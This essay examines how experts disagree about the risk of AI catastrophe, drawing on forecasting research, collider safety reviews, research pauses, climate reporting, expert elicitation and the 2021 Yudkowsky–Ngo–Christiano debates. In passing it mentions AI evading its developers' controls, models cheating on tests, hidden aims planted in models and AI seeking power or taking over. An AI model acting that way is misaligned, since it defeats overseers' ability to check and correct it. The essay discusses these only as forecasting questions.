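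Brysse and colleagues propose a plausible mechanism, supported by interviews, but the evidence for an overall bias is weak. The mechanism probably affects some AI researchers. An academic who fears ridicule for taking extinction seriously has a reason to give a low estimate or none at all. Someone whose colleagues all expect catastrophe may feel the opposite pressure, since an estimate of 30% could sound restrained to them. Readers need to know whose approval a forecaster wants to guess whether concern for reputation raises or lowers the forecaster's estimate.

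### Political experts and the price of metals

Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting the forecasts he analyzed in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). They came from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. For many questions, the experts gave probabilities that something, such as economic growth or political freedom, would increase, decrease or stay about the same. On average, they would have done better by giving each outcome the same probability.

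Some of the experts Tetlock studied were generally pessimistic and others optimistic, but this made little difference to their accuracy. Their way of thinking mattered more. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's names for two types of thinker. "Hedgehogs" explain most events by one big idea, while "foxes" combine many smaller ones and admit doubt more readily. The foxes forecast better. Hedgehogs did especially badly with long-range forecasts in their own subjects, where they knew enough to find support for whatever they already believed.

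Hedgehogs were also good at explaining away their failures. An expert who predicted that Quebec would leave Canada could point out that the 1995 referendum on sovereignty failed by only about one percentage point. Such excuses are sometimes correct, but an expert who always has one won't learn from being wrong. Tetlock also found that the experts the media consulted most tended to be less accurate, perhaps because a confident story makes better television than a cautious one.

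The media probably select AI forecasts in the same way, since "everyone will die" and "this is all hype" both make better headlines than "perhaps 5%". Tetlock's results are a reason to be wary of near-certainty based on a single theory, such as that almost any superintelligence will seek power or that AI will spread like every earlier technology. They don't show that either theory is false. Hedgehogs make more extreme predictions, so they are occasionally right about an upheaval that more cautious forecasters miss.

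A famous bet shows how hard it can be to test such a theory. The biologist Paul Ehrlich believed that population growth would exhaust the world's resources, while the economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would make them more plentiful. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

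Simon won clearly, but the timing helped him. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski calculated in 2010 that if people had made the same bet in every year from 1900, Ehrlich would have won about 61% of the time. Pooley and Tupy later measured the metals' prices against wages instead of general inflation, and found that Simon would have won about 70% of the time. The result depended on the starting year and the measure, so a single decade could not settle who understood resources better.

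The bet was also a poor test of Ehrlich's most alarming claim. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. That did not happen, and the forecast would have been wrong even if copper had doubled in price. Failed forecasts like this can still do harm. Burgess and colleagues write that fears of overpopulation contributed to China's one-child policy, which led to as many as 100 million coerced abortions.

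People who bet on AI's progress by 2030 face both problems with Ehrlich's bet. The chosen years may be unusual, and what they can measure may have little to do with the disaster they disagree about. Making several bets with different deadlines would help, as would agreeing beforehand on how much each result should change anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

### Why a harsh judgement can sound clever

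An audience may give pessimists too much credit even if the pessimists are unbiased. In *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile showed people edited extracts from positive and negative book reviews. Readers rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent, competent and expert, though less likeable. They did so even when independent judges had found the positive review better written and more forceful.

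Amabile measured how reviewers came across, not how accurate their reviews were, so the experiment is not evidence that negative people are usually wrong. It was also about book reviews, but if the effect extends to forecasts, a person who predicts doom could seem deeper than one who expects things to go well, which might help gloomy experts become well known.

But the effect could just as easily favour sceptics. Someone who calls the case for AI catastrophe naive is also giving a harsh review, and may seem cleverer than someone who finds the case partly convincing. Readers can guard against this by looking for the reasons behind a dismissive remark, whether it is about an AI company's safety plan or a forecast of extinction.

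### The kind of feedback that corrects bias

The Weather Channel's error was easy to find because rain is common and nobody disputes whether it has fallen. If its 20% forecasts were right, it should rain on about 20 of every 100 days with that forecast. A viewer who recorded 100 such days would have seen rain on five or six, and the chance of so few wet days is less than one in a thousand if the true probability is 20%. Bickel and Kim had 4,930 such forecasts, counting only those made for the same day.

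Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction by AI and another gives 1%. If we could observe 50 separate civilisations, we could probably tell who was closer. The first forecaster would expect about five to die out, and if that forecast were right, the chance of all 50 surviving would be only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But we have only one civilisation, and we can record its result only if it survives.

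| Forecast | Wait for the outcome | Comparable cases | What a forecaster can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain today | Hours | Thousands | Whether forecasts were too wet or too dry |
| Survival of a hospice patient | Usually weeks | A median of eight hospice referrals a year for each doctor | Whether estimates were too hopeful or too gloomy, if the doctor records them and hears of the death |
| Global sea-level rise | Decades | A few major reports | The direction of the error, perhaps after retirement |
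| Metal prices after ten years | Ten years | One bet, on five related prices | Very little from a single decade |
| AI's scores on a test | Months or a few years | Dozens of related questions | Whether progress was faster or slower than expected |
| Extinction by AI | Until the deadline | One | Only that a high estimate may have been too high |

Feedback corrects bias best when the forecaster has written down a probability, the result is clear, and similar cases recur often. It must also be able to reveal both too much pessimism and too much optimism, which it can't do for forecasts of extinction. Every year that passes safely gives pessimists a small reason to lower their estimates, but optimists would not survive an extinction to learn that they were wrong. Forecasters who relied only on this feedback would gradually become more optimistic, however large the danger was.

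People can get better feedback on some parts of a forecast of AI catastrophe, such as how fast AI improves or how often it evades its developers' controls. But being good at forecasting these may not make someone good at forecasting extinction. Even within medicine, doctors seem to have been well calibrated about groups of similar cancer patients but far too optimistic about how long individual hospice patients would live.

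## Choosing a procedure for expert disagreement from other fields

Physicists had to judge whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth without being able to test this safely, and engineers have to design nuclear power stations to withstand the worst earthquake expected in 10,000 years without waiting to observe it. Experts in these fields have had to deal with disagreement about disasters without the feedback that weather forecasters get from comparing their forecasts with the weather. Their procedures are worth copying only where AI research has what each one depends on, such as a theory that both sides accept or questions with known answers.

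### Outside safety review

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start a collider that smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson 2016) traces the worry about it to a science magazine reader who asked whether the machine might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but that it might make a strangelet, a speck of an exotic form of matter that nobody has ever observed. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could in theory absorb ordinary matter until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across. Wilczek thought this implausible. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

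Physicists could not test the collider safely, so they looked for similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays, which are particles moving at nearly the speed of light, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would probably no longer exist.

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, used the same argument for its Large Hadron Collider. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) starts from the measured rate at which sufficiently energetic cosmic rays hit the Earth, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per square centimetre per second. Multiplying by the Earth's area (5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres) and its age (1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds) gives more than 3 × 10²² collisions. About 2 × 10¹⁷ were expected in the collider's two main detectors combined, so the Earth had already undergone the equivalent of the whole experiment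 about 100,000 times.

The cosmic-ray argument has a loophole, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move fast and might pass through the Earth, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answer that electrically charged black holes would stop inside the Earth or the Sun despite their speed. Neutral ones would stop inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser and still exist.

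This is a good argument, and any physicist can check it without trusting the people who made it. The reviewers still made mistakes. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that one of the Brookhaven calculations showed only that the risk was below about one in 10,000, which the reviewers had called "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase and refined the limit to one in 100,000. This was an upper limit, so the true risk could be zero, and the reviewers also thought that theory alone ruled out the disaster. But with six billion people alive, the limit still allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. Kent calculated that matching official radiation rules would require a risk no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even without counting future generations.

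A European team made a cruder error when it wrote that the Brookhaven collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, because its figures were consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth during that time. Ord and colleagues report that the collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. The argument did not account for the fact that only survivors can look back on the record, which would therefore look safe even if the risk were high. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

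Outsiders found all three mistakes, none of which reversed the conclusion. This is somewhat reassuring about collider safety, but less so about how the laboratories chose their reviewers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017) cites the judge Richard Posner, according to whom every member of the Brookhaven panel either planned to take part in the experiments or wanted the results for their own work. Johnson also complains that all five of the 2008 reviewers worked in CERN's theory division, although the review's title page places one of them at an institute in Moscow. Disinterested experts were hard to find because, by CERN's own account, half the world's particle physicists do research there. John Ellis, one of the reviewers, later called such safety reviews "a foregone conclusion".

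Johnson is also suspicious because the reasons for confidence kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that CERN's collider might make one, and CERN's next panel said that any black hole would evaporate. After a pioneer of the evaporation theory questioned it, CERN commissioned the argument from dense stars. Honest researchers replacing a weak argument with a better one would behave the same way as people who had decided on the answer beforehand, so the only way to tell which happened is to check the latest argument.

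Kent proposes agreeing on an acceptable risk in advance, doing the research well before the experiment, and bringing in experts with no stake in it. An agreed limit helps only if someone can calculate the experiment's risk. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have cancelled the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the project, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton must have made the figure up.

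### Voluntary pauses by the people doing the work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg, who had planned such an experiment, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the two riskiest types of experiment. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide how to resume. They matched the precautions to the estimated danger, from ordinary laboratory hygiene up to sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and agreed not to do a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules in 1976 and gradually relaxed them as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents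 did not happen.

Scientists seem to have kept to the pause, which gave them time to think. It was fairly easy to keep because few laboratories had the technique, most of them depended on public money, and the delay set them back only months. The organisers made the problem more manageable by setting aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, so nobody dealt with either. They also gave the public little say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings and temporarily stopped some of the work at Harvard.

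Another group of biologists has tried to stop a line of research at a much earlier stage. Large biological molecules can exist in mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and living things almost always use only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that its natural enemies might be unable to attack it. They asked that nobody create one without convincing evidence of safety.

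Some of the scientists warning against mirror life had been trying to create it. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay as former enthusiasts, and notes that the group includes recipients of a $3 million US grant awarded in 2019 to build synthetic mirror cells. People who argue against their own research are hard to accuse of protecting their careers, so their warning deserves more weight than the same words from a lifelong opponent of biotechnology. Their warning doesn't settle the biology, though. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms, says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would be "at a gross competitive disadvantage". Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, says in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*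 that mirror organisms are far beyond present science, and is among those who consider a broad moratorium on early research premature.

A non-profit that grew out of the group that issued the warning sensibly asked the US National Academies, which had not taken a side, to hold a workshop. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of the workshop, records that participants held a variety of views about the threat and lacked much of the evidence needed to assess it. James Smith of the non-profit called for unambiguous technical milestones at which researchers would stop and weigh the evidence. Ellington, the sceptic, suggested that one might be a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. People can evidently agree on where to stop before they agree on how serious the threat is.

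It is unclear whether anyone will stop. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, but according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, Britain's main public research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisers, quoted in BBC Science Focus, warned that the ability to make mirror life is growing and that falling costs could let more people attempt it. The pause is also easy to keep for now, since most experts think mirror life is one to three decades away, as Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports, but it will be harder to keep when somebody is a year from succeeding.

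### Graded language and written replies

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts more effort into reporting disagreements clearly than into ending them. Its reports use two scales. One expresses likelihood, with "very likely" meaning at least 90% and "unlikely" meaning at most 33%. The other expresses confidence, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree.

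The panel's 2021 report shows why two scales are useful. The panel projected that if emissions were very high, the sea would likely rise by 63 to 101 cm by 2100. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise close to 2 metres, because scientists don't understand well how ice sheets collapse. Without the second figure, readers would miss the possible disaster, but if it were the only figure, they would mistake it for a forecast. People who state a p(doom) usually give a single number, so they have to choose between these mistakes.

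The panel also invites experts and governments to comment on its drafts. The authors must answer every comment in writing, and the panel publishes both comments and answers. They answered about 78,000 comments on the physical-science part of the 2021 report. Critics can therefore see whether the authors considered their objection and why they rejected it, which is much more useful than being told that experts agree.

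Written answers to reviewers can still be bad ones. The IPCC's 2007 report said that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong. Reviewers had queried the claim, but the authors had not dealt with the queries properly. Readers can also misunderstand the graded words. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that members of the public took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped. Neither scale gives authors a way to decide what probability to write down.

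### Asking experts for the whole range of views

Engineers who build nuclear power stations need to estimate the probability of earthquakes larger than any recorded nearby. In the 1980s, two large studies of sites in the eastern United States produced very different estimates. A committee of specialists investigated the discrepancy and, in advice published in 1997, attributed much of it to how the organisers had questioned the experts and combined their opinions.

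The committee responded by separating two jobs that experts usually do at once. A "proponent" argues for a particular model of how earthquakes behave. An "evaluator" must give some weight to every model that a well-informed specialist could defend, even if the evaluator privately thinks one of them is right. A full study takes several workshops. The evaluators first decide which questions affect the answer most and collect the data. They then hear and question the proponents, and later present their draft weights for criticism. Independent reviewers check throughout that the evaluators leave nothing out and give reasons for each weight.

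Swiss nuclear operators paid for one of the most elaborate studies of this kind, which ended in 2004. It produced higher estimates of the hazard than earlier work, with a very wide range of uncertainty. The operators then paid for a second study, which took until 2013, to try to narrow the range. The procedure is slow and expensive, and people may dislike the answer enough to start again, though it did show which assumptions produced the high figures. The procedure can't protect against an error that the whole field shares, because a view that nobody defends gets no weight.

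### Weighting experts by their performance

Evaluators choose weights by judgement, but Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, prefers to base them on how experts perform in a test. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain the steps in *Expert Elicitation*. The organisers write roughly ten test questions from the experts' field. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The experts then answer the study's main questions in the same way.

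Each expert gets two scores, accuracy and information. Accuracy measures how well the expert's ranges fit the true values. On ten questions, an expert with good 90% ranges should miss about one. The chance of missing three or more by bad luck is 7%, four or more 1%, and five or more 0.2%. Information is higher for narrower ranges, because saying that a city has between ten and ten million inhabitants is accurate but unhelpful. The organisers multiply the two scores, drop anyone whose accuracy is too low, and weight the remaining experts in proportion to the product.

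In an invented example with three experts, the organisers drop anyone whose accuracy is below 0.05. Accuracy here depends only on misses, whereas Cooke's full score also depends on how evenly the true values fall above and below the middle estimates.

| | Clara | Dev | Ella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers outside the 90% range | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| Information | 1 | 2 | 3 |
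| Product | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.006 |
| Weight | 82% | 18% | 0 |
| Estimated chance of a disaster | 2% | 10% | 60% |

The combined estimate is 24% with equal weights and about 3.4% with performance weights (0.82 × 2% + 0.18 × 10%). Performance weighting does not inherently favor low estimates. If Clara had said 60% and Ella 2%, the equal-weight average would still be 24%, but the performance-weighted estimate would be 51%.

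Weights can be as lopsided in real studies. In a study of the damage that invasive species do to the Great Lakes, nine experts answered thirteen test questions, and two of the experts received all the weight, 35% and 65%. Weighting everyone equally would hardly have changed the central estimates, but it would have made the ranges 34% wider on average. Colson and Cooke also looked at 33 studies with about 320 experts, and only 87 of the experts had an accuracy score above 0.05. Reputation can't replace testing, because experts' ratings of one another matched years of experience and publications but not performance.

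Performance weights usually do better than equal weights on test questions that the analysts hold back, as they did in 26 of the 33 studies. Nobody knows how much better they do on the questions the experts were consulted to answer, because those answers rarely become known. They had become known for only two of 45 earlier studies. People have still used the method for events without precedent. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) weighted experts by their performance on questions about past changes in food prices, and had them forecast prices after Britain left the European Union. This assumes that someone who understands ordinary price changes also understands an extraordinary one.

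Another problem, and a serious one for AI, is that the score treats the test questions as independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that when questions share a cause, one surprise can make a well-calibrated expert miss many answers at once and score very badly. In its simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of good experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones. The four AI questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were dependent in this way.

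### Adversarial collaboration

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman disliked the usual way in which scientists argue, with a critique, a reply and a rejoinder in which nobody admits a mistake. He proposed that opponents run a study together, by rules roughly like these:

1. They choose a neutral arbiter, who keeps the data and helps to settle disputes about procedure.
2. They design a test that could embarrass either side. Each says beforehand what result would change their mind, at least a little, and how they would explain an unwelcome one, and the arbiter writes it down.
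3. They accept that the first study will probably be inconclusive, and each side may propose another.
4. They publish the results together whatever happens, including any disagreement that remains.

The second rule does most of the work, because people are very good at explaining away a result once they have seen it.

Kahneman followed his own advice with mixed success. He and Ralph Hertwig ran joint experiments on errors in judging probability, published in 2001, but still disagreed about what the results meant. A later attempt went better. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000 a year, but Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising well beyond that. With Barbara Mellers as arbiter, Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data and found that both were partly right. Happiness levelled off among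 the unhappiest fifth of people and kept rising for most others. Kahneman's original questions had been too coarse to distinguish happy people from very happy ones.

They could settle their disagreement because they both trusted the same data to measure happiness. The concerned and sceptical forecasters who tried an adversarial collaboration on AI had no comparable data for extinction, and their estimates barely changed.

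### Which of these needs AI research can meet

| Procedure | Shared theory | Test questions | Few practitioners | Neutral convenor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside safety review | Needed to put a limit on the risk | Not needed | Not needed | Needed to choose reviewers without a stake |
| Voluntary pause | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, unless somebody can enforce it | Useful for agreeing where to stop |
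| Graded language and written replies | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed to hold the authors to the rules |
| Whole range of views | Enough to say which views are defensible | Not needed | Not needed | Needed to choose evaluators and reviewers |
| Performance weighting | Not needed | Needed, with varied causes | Not needed | Needed to set and mark the test |
| Adversarial collaboration | Enough to agree what a result would mean | One good experiment may do | Not needed | Needed as arbiter |

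AI research lacks the kind of shared theory that made the collider reviews possible. Wilczek and Kent accepted the same physics, whereas Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about whether training produces dangerous goals at all. Collider reviewers could also draw on evidence from similar collisions in nature, but there are no natural superintelligences to study. A review panel therefore could not honestly certify that a new system has less than a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. It could still check whether a company's tests support the company's claims. If it followed Kent and set the standard before seeing the results, it would be harder to accuse the panel of choosing a standard to fit them.

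Test questions are easier to find, but most of the obvious ones are about how fast AI will improve. A better set would include questions whose answers depend on different causes. Forecasters might predict how often a new model will cheat in an unfamiliar test, whether auditors will find a hidden aim that colleagues have planted in a model, and how many months a legislature will take to pass a particular law. The resulting weights would be worth using for forecasts of the next few years. Using them for forecasts of extinction would be much more speculative, since there was no clear link in the tournament between people's short-range accuracy and their long-range estimates.

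The number of practitioners is promising, since only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. But the biologists of 1974 gave up some months of research, while an AI company that paused alone could lose its customers and investors to a rival. *Pacing the Frontier* therefore asked for ways to slow everyone down together. The mirror-life workshop suggests starting more modestly, by naming the stopping points now. One might be the first AI system that can carry out a whole AI research programme without people. Sceptics who think such a system is decades away could agree to stop there without giving up much or changing their estimate of the risk.

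A neutral convenor is the easiest requirement to meet, because national academies and government institutes already do this work. Neutral experts are harder to find, because many of the people who know most about AI are paid by AI companies or by donors who fear extinction, and sceptics have reputations to defend. The earthquake procedure suits this problem best, because it lets committed people argue as proponents and has others weigh their arguments.

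Suppose AI evaluators gave a weight of 20% to a view on which the risk of catastrophe is 50%, a weight of 50% to a view on which it is 5%, and a weight of 30% to a view on which it is 0.1%. The total would be about 12.5%. Ten percentage points of that come from the first view, so halving its weight and giving the difference to the third view would cut the total to about 7.5%. The evaluators would then know which argument to examine next, and they could report how little confidence they had in the total, as the climate paper does.

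## How AI researchers have conducted their disagreement

Arguments about AI catastrophe seldom have an arbiter, or an organiser who makes participants answer their critics. Most take place on forums, blogs and X, where both sides choose their own rules. Readers can still learn from them if participants describe the opposing view in terms its holders accept, identify the point on which the disagreement depends, make predictions that somebody can score, and leave others free to dissent.

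The most detailed record of the disagreement is a series of online conversations that Eliezer Yudkowsky held in late 2021 with Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano and other AI researchers. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, published the logs almost unedited, so readers can see the misunderstandings as well as the arguments.

### Describing the opposing view

Ngo and Yudkowsky held their first session on 5 September. Afterwards Ngo summarised Yudkowsky's position and asked for corrections. In one line, Ngo wrote that people's alignment techniques "will not be good enough" for the AI they would need to build. Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to giving up. Ngo changed the phrase to "very far from adequate" but kept "will". Yudkowsky objected again, because he was predicting failure only if people carried on much as they were. The correction took two days, and Yudkowsky accepted the line once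 Ngo had added "on our current trajectory".

Yudkowsky also asked readers not to describe any particular argument as his "main" one. He picks arguments to address whatever each opponent finds hard to accept, so someone who reads one conversation can report his replies but can't infer what he thinks matters most. The request is fair, but a critic who refutes one of his replies may find out only that it wasn't an important one. Readers would learn more if Yudkowsky said which argument, if it failed, would most reduce his estimate of the risk.

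He was less careful about other people's views. Early in the first session he suggested that people who think alignment is fairly easy often have a particular method in mind and haven't noticed which step is hard. Ngo answered that he had no method in mind and was uncertain how hard the problem would be.

Christiano and Yudkowsky never agreed on a summary of their disagreement. In November 2021, Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from much less play than earlier programs needed, as possibly "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". Christiano replied that he expects sudden jumps to be rare where many people are working on something valuable, and few had been working on this problem. He might give such a jump a 10% chance, and someone who gives ten events a 10% chance each should expect about one to happen. Yudkowsky later wrote that he was "unable to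 operate my model of your model", and Christiano wrote that he had "mostly given up". Yudkowsky's complaint that Christiano offered too few concrete examples seems reasonable. But a reader who relied on Yudkowsky's description of Christiano's view would have counted EfficientZero as strong evidence against it, and Christiano's own description does not support that conclusion.

Mathematicians had similar trouble in 2026. In July Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years. He then gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Klainerman calls these predictions as irresponsible as forecasts that AI will soon kill everyone, particularly because they demoralise young mathematicians. He attributes this pessimism about the subject to a mistaken belief that mathematics is mainly about proving theorems. But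 Tsimerman says he also predicted that AI would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions, which is much of the work that Klainerman expects to remain human. Klainerman has separate reasons for doubting that AI can do such work, but Tsimerman would probably deny believing that mathematics is mainly about proving theorems.

The charge of irresponsibility is also weak. A discouraging forecast can be correct, and if it is, a student choosing a career would want to hear it. Klainerman's complaint that Tsimerman spoke with "full confidence" is better, because students would have known how seriously to take the warning if Tsimerman had given a probability.

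Timothy Gowers handled a disagreement well by stating exactly which sentences he rejected and why, so that the other side could answer him. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration about the damage that AI companies are doing to mathematics by treating its problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, introduced it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The declaration is about mathematics, not extinction. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) quotes the sentences he could not accept, which treat solving problems as only a tool for reaching understanding. He thinks that many good mathematicians, himself included, seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he did not want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. He also discloses his contacts at OpenAI and his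 free access to its models, and says that the company has never paid him.

### Finding the crux

Ngo hoped that AI could help people solve the alignment problem before any AI could take over the world. Yudkowsky thought that an AI capable of this would already be extremely dangerous, and Ngo recognised that as a crux. They then found a more basic disagreement behind it, about whether an AI can be far better than people at understanding the world without also being good at pursuing goals in it.

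Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. Ngo replied that people are good at seeking power because their ancestors had to survive and compete, whereas an AI that learns only to prove theorems would have no such history. He added that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do some reasoning but had little ability to pursue goals.

Yudkowsky and Ngo made some progress by finding the crux of their disagreement, but they did not agree on what evidence would settle it. Yudkowsky granted that a "shallow" system might prove a famous conjecture by drawing on many memorised patterns, and was more worried about an AI that could do science as well as Einstein. AI has since proved theorems that had defeated the best mathematicians, and it has not taken over the world. This seems to support Ngo, but Yudkowsky had allowed for something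 of the kind, and the companies used large teams of AI agents, which are quite unlike the specialised theorem-prover Ngo described.

The conversation stalled over what Yudkowsky calls consequentialism, which is roughly searching through possible actions for ones that lead to a chosen result. He thinks that this search is what makes any mind effective, and that it is dangerous by default. He compares people who hope to build a capable AI without it to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who answer each refutation with a more complicated design. He said that he had never managed to convey the idea by argument and that people might need homework exercises, which he didn't know how to write. Ngo offered to stop objecting for a while and try to learn. According to MIRI, Ngo was still sceptical on 14 September that the idea was much use for making predictions. Without the exercises, a reader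 can't tell whether the idea is true but hard to teach, or just confused.

Christiano and Yudkowsky were better at identifying a crux of their disagreement than at describing each other's views. Christiano expected AI's effects to grow gradually as companies scaled up existing methods. Yudkowsky expected the decisive advance to take people by surprise and lead very quickly to AI that could save or destroy the world. He asked whether Christiano's view depended on that advance coming from a crowded area of research rather than a neglected one. Christiano said it did, and that a big AI application built on a clever insight in a field where few people were working would seriously challenge his view. So far the leading models have come from the best-funded research in AI, as Christiano expected, but Yudkowsky could still be right about the decisive advance.

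Most people who argue about AI never reach a crux. Gowers pictures the arguments on any large issue in layers. The bottom layer holds the objections that occur to everyone, the second holds the usual replies, the third holds replies to those, and so on. He asks anyone whose reason for dismissing the risk comes from the bottom layer to look up the replies to it, and then to find replies to those.

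Gowers learned this partly by getting it wrong. In November 2024 Yudkowsky publicly asked for a long recorded conversation with a well-known scientist who would press him on why credible people fear extinction. Somebody suggested Gowers, and the two recorded a three-hour conversation in January 2025 that was never released. Gowers guesses that this was because he took the risk much less seriously than Yudkowsky and offered little beyond the bottom layer, though he also had trouble with his sound. For a long time he avoided reading further, partly because he feared discovering moral responsibilities he did not want. When another mathematician gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in autumn 2026, he finished it within 24 hours and thought it better than the reviews had led him to expect.

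If he is right about why the recording never appeared, withholding it was a mistake. Most newcomers have bottom-layer objections, and they could have heard an excellent mathematician raise them and Yudkowsky reply. But reaching a higher layer does not make someone right, because a standard reply can also be wrong.

### Making predictions that someone can score

Christiano repeatedly offered to bet on any event Yudkowsky chose, preferably in AI. When Yudkowsky asked for forecasts for 2024, Christiano gave rough ones, such as a one in three chance that Tesla would have fully self-driving cars by then. Yudkowsky found it hard to suggest an event in return. He thinks the future is mostly unpredictable, and he often agreed with Christiano's unexciting forecasts for the next few years.

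Some of the real disagreements between Yudkowsky and Christiano were poorly suited to betting. Yudkowsky thought it less likely than Christiano did that the world economy would double over some four-year period before the world ended. But it would be hard for Yudkowsky to win a bet on this until the end was close, when the money would be of little use to him.

They managed to settle on one clean prediction. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded that he gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. They staked only their reputations. Taking the figures as exactly 8% and 16%, a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of

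0.16 / 0.08 = 2,

and four years without one would favour Christiano by 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1. In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and a commenter later reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

A reader who began with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of Christiano's general outlook should therefore move to 3 to 2 at most, or from 75% to 60%. A reader who began at 100 to 1 would need seven independent results like this one before favouring Yudkowsky. Christiano thought it reasonable to move much less, because neither of them had thought carefully about the Olympiad and the result would be weak evidence about whether AI progress is smooth. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives another reason for caution. By bad luck, the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could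 already solve, and the sixth was far harder than anything AI had managed. After the result, one reader of the original post admitted losing track of what the disagreement had been about.

Christiano did something more useful than betting when he wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his estimates, giving figures that readers can hold him to. He would raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. In September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he suspected adding more layers to existing networks would not by itself lead to a "GPT-6 which is a true AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This is much harder to check. OpenAI has since released a GPT-6, but Yudkowsky didn't define a true AGI, and developers have changed much more than the number of layers.

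Of the two mathematicians, Tsimerman, who was accused of irresponsibility, also made the forecast that is easier to score. His "few years" is vague, but by about 2030 people should be able to say whether he was roughly right. Klainerman expects people to go on supplying the new ideas that AI needs "for the foreseeable future", which has no date.

Overall, the field does worst at making predictions. Two of its most careful debaters spent weeks looking for a test of their disagreement. Four years later, the search had produced one result, on a question neither man thought central, and it should shift the odds between their views by at most a factor of two.

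### "Doomers", "optimists" and "deniers"

The best argument against naming camps is that labels strengthen the group loyalties that already make estimates hard to revise. If a well-known "doomer" halves their estimate of the risk after reading a good paper, opponents can claim a victory.

Whether a researcher is called an optimist or a pessimist also depends on who else is in the conversation. Christiano was the optimist when he debated Yudkowsky in 2021, but a November 2026 headline described him as warning the public that they could be "dead or enslaved". He may have grown more worried since the debate, though he would probably still look like an optimist beside Yudkowsky.

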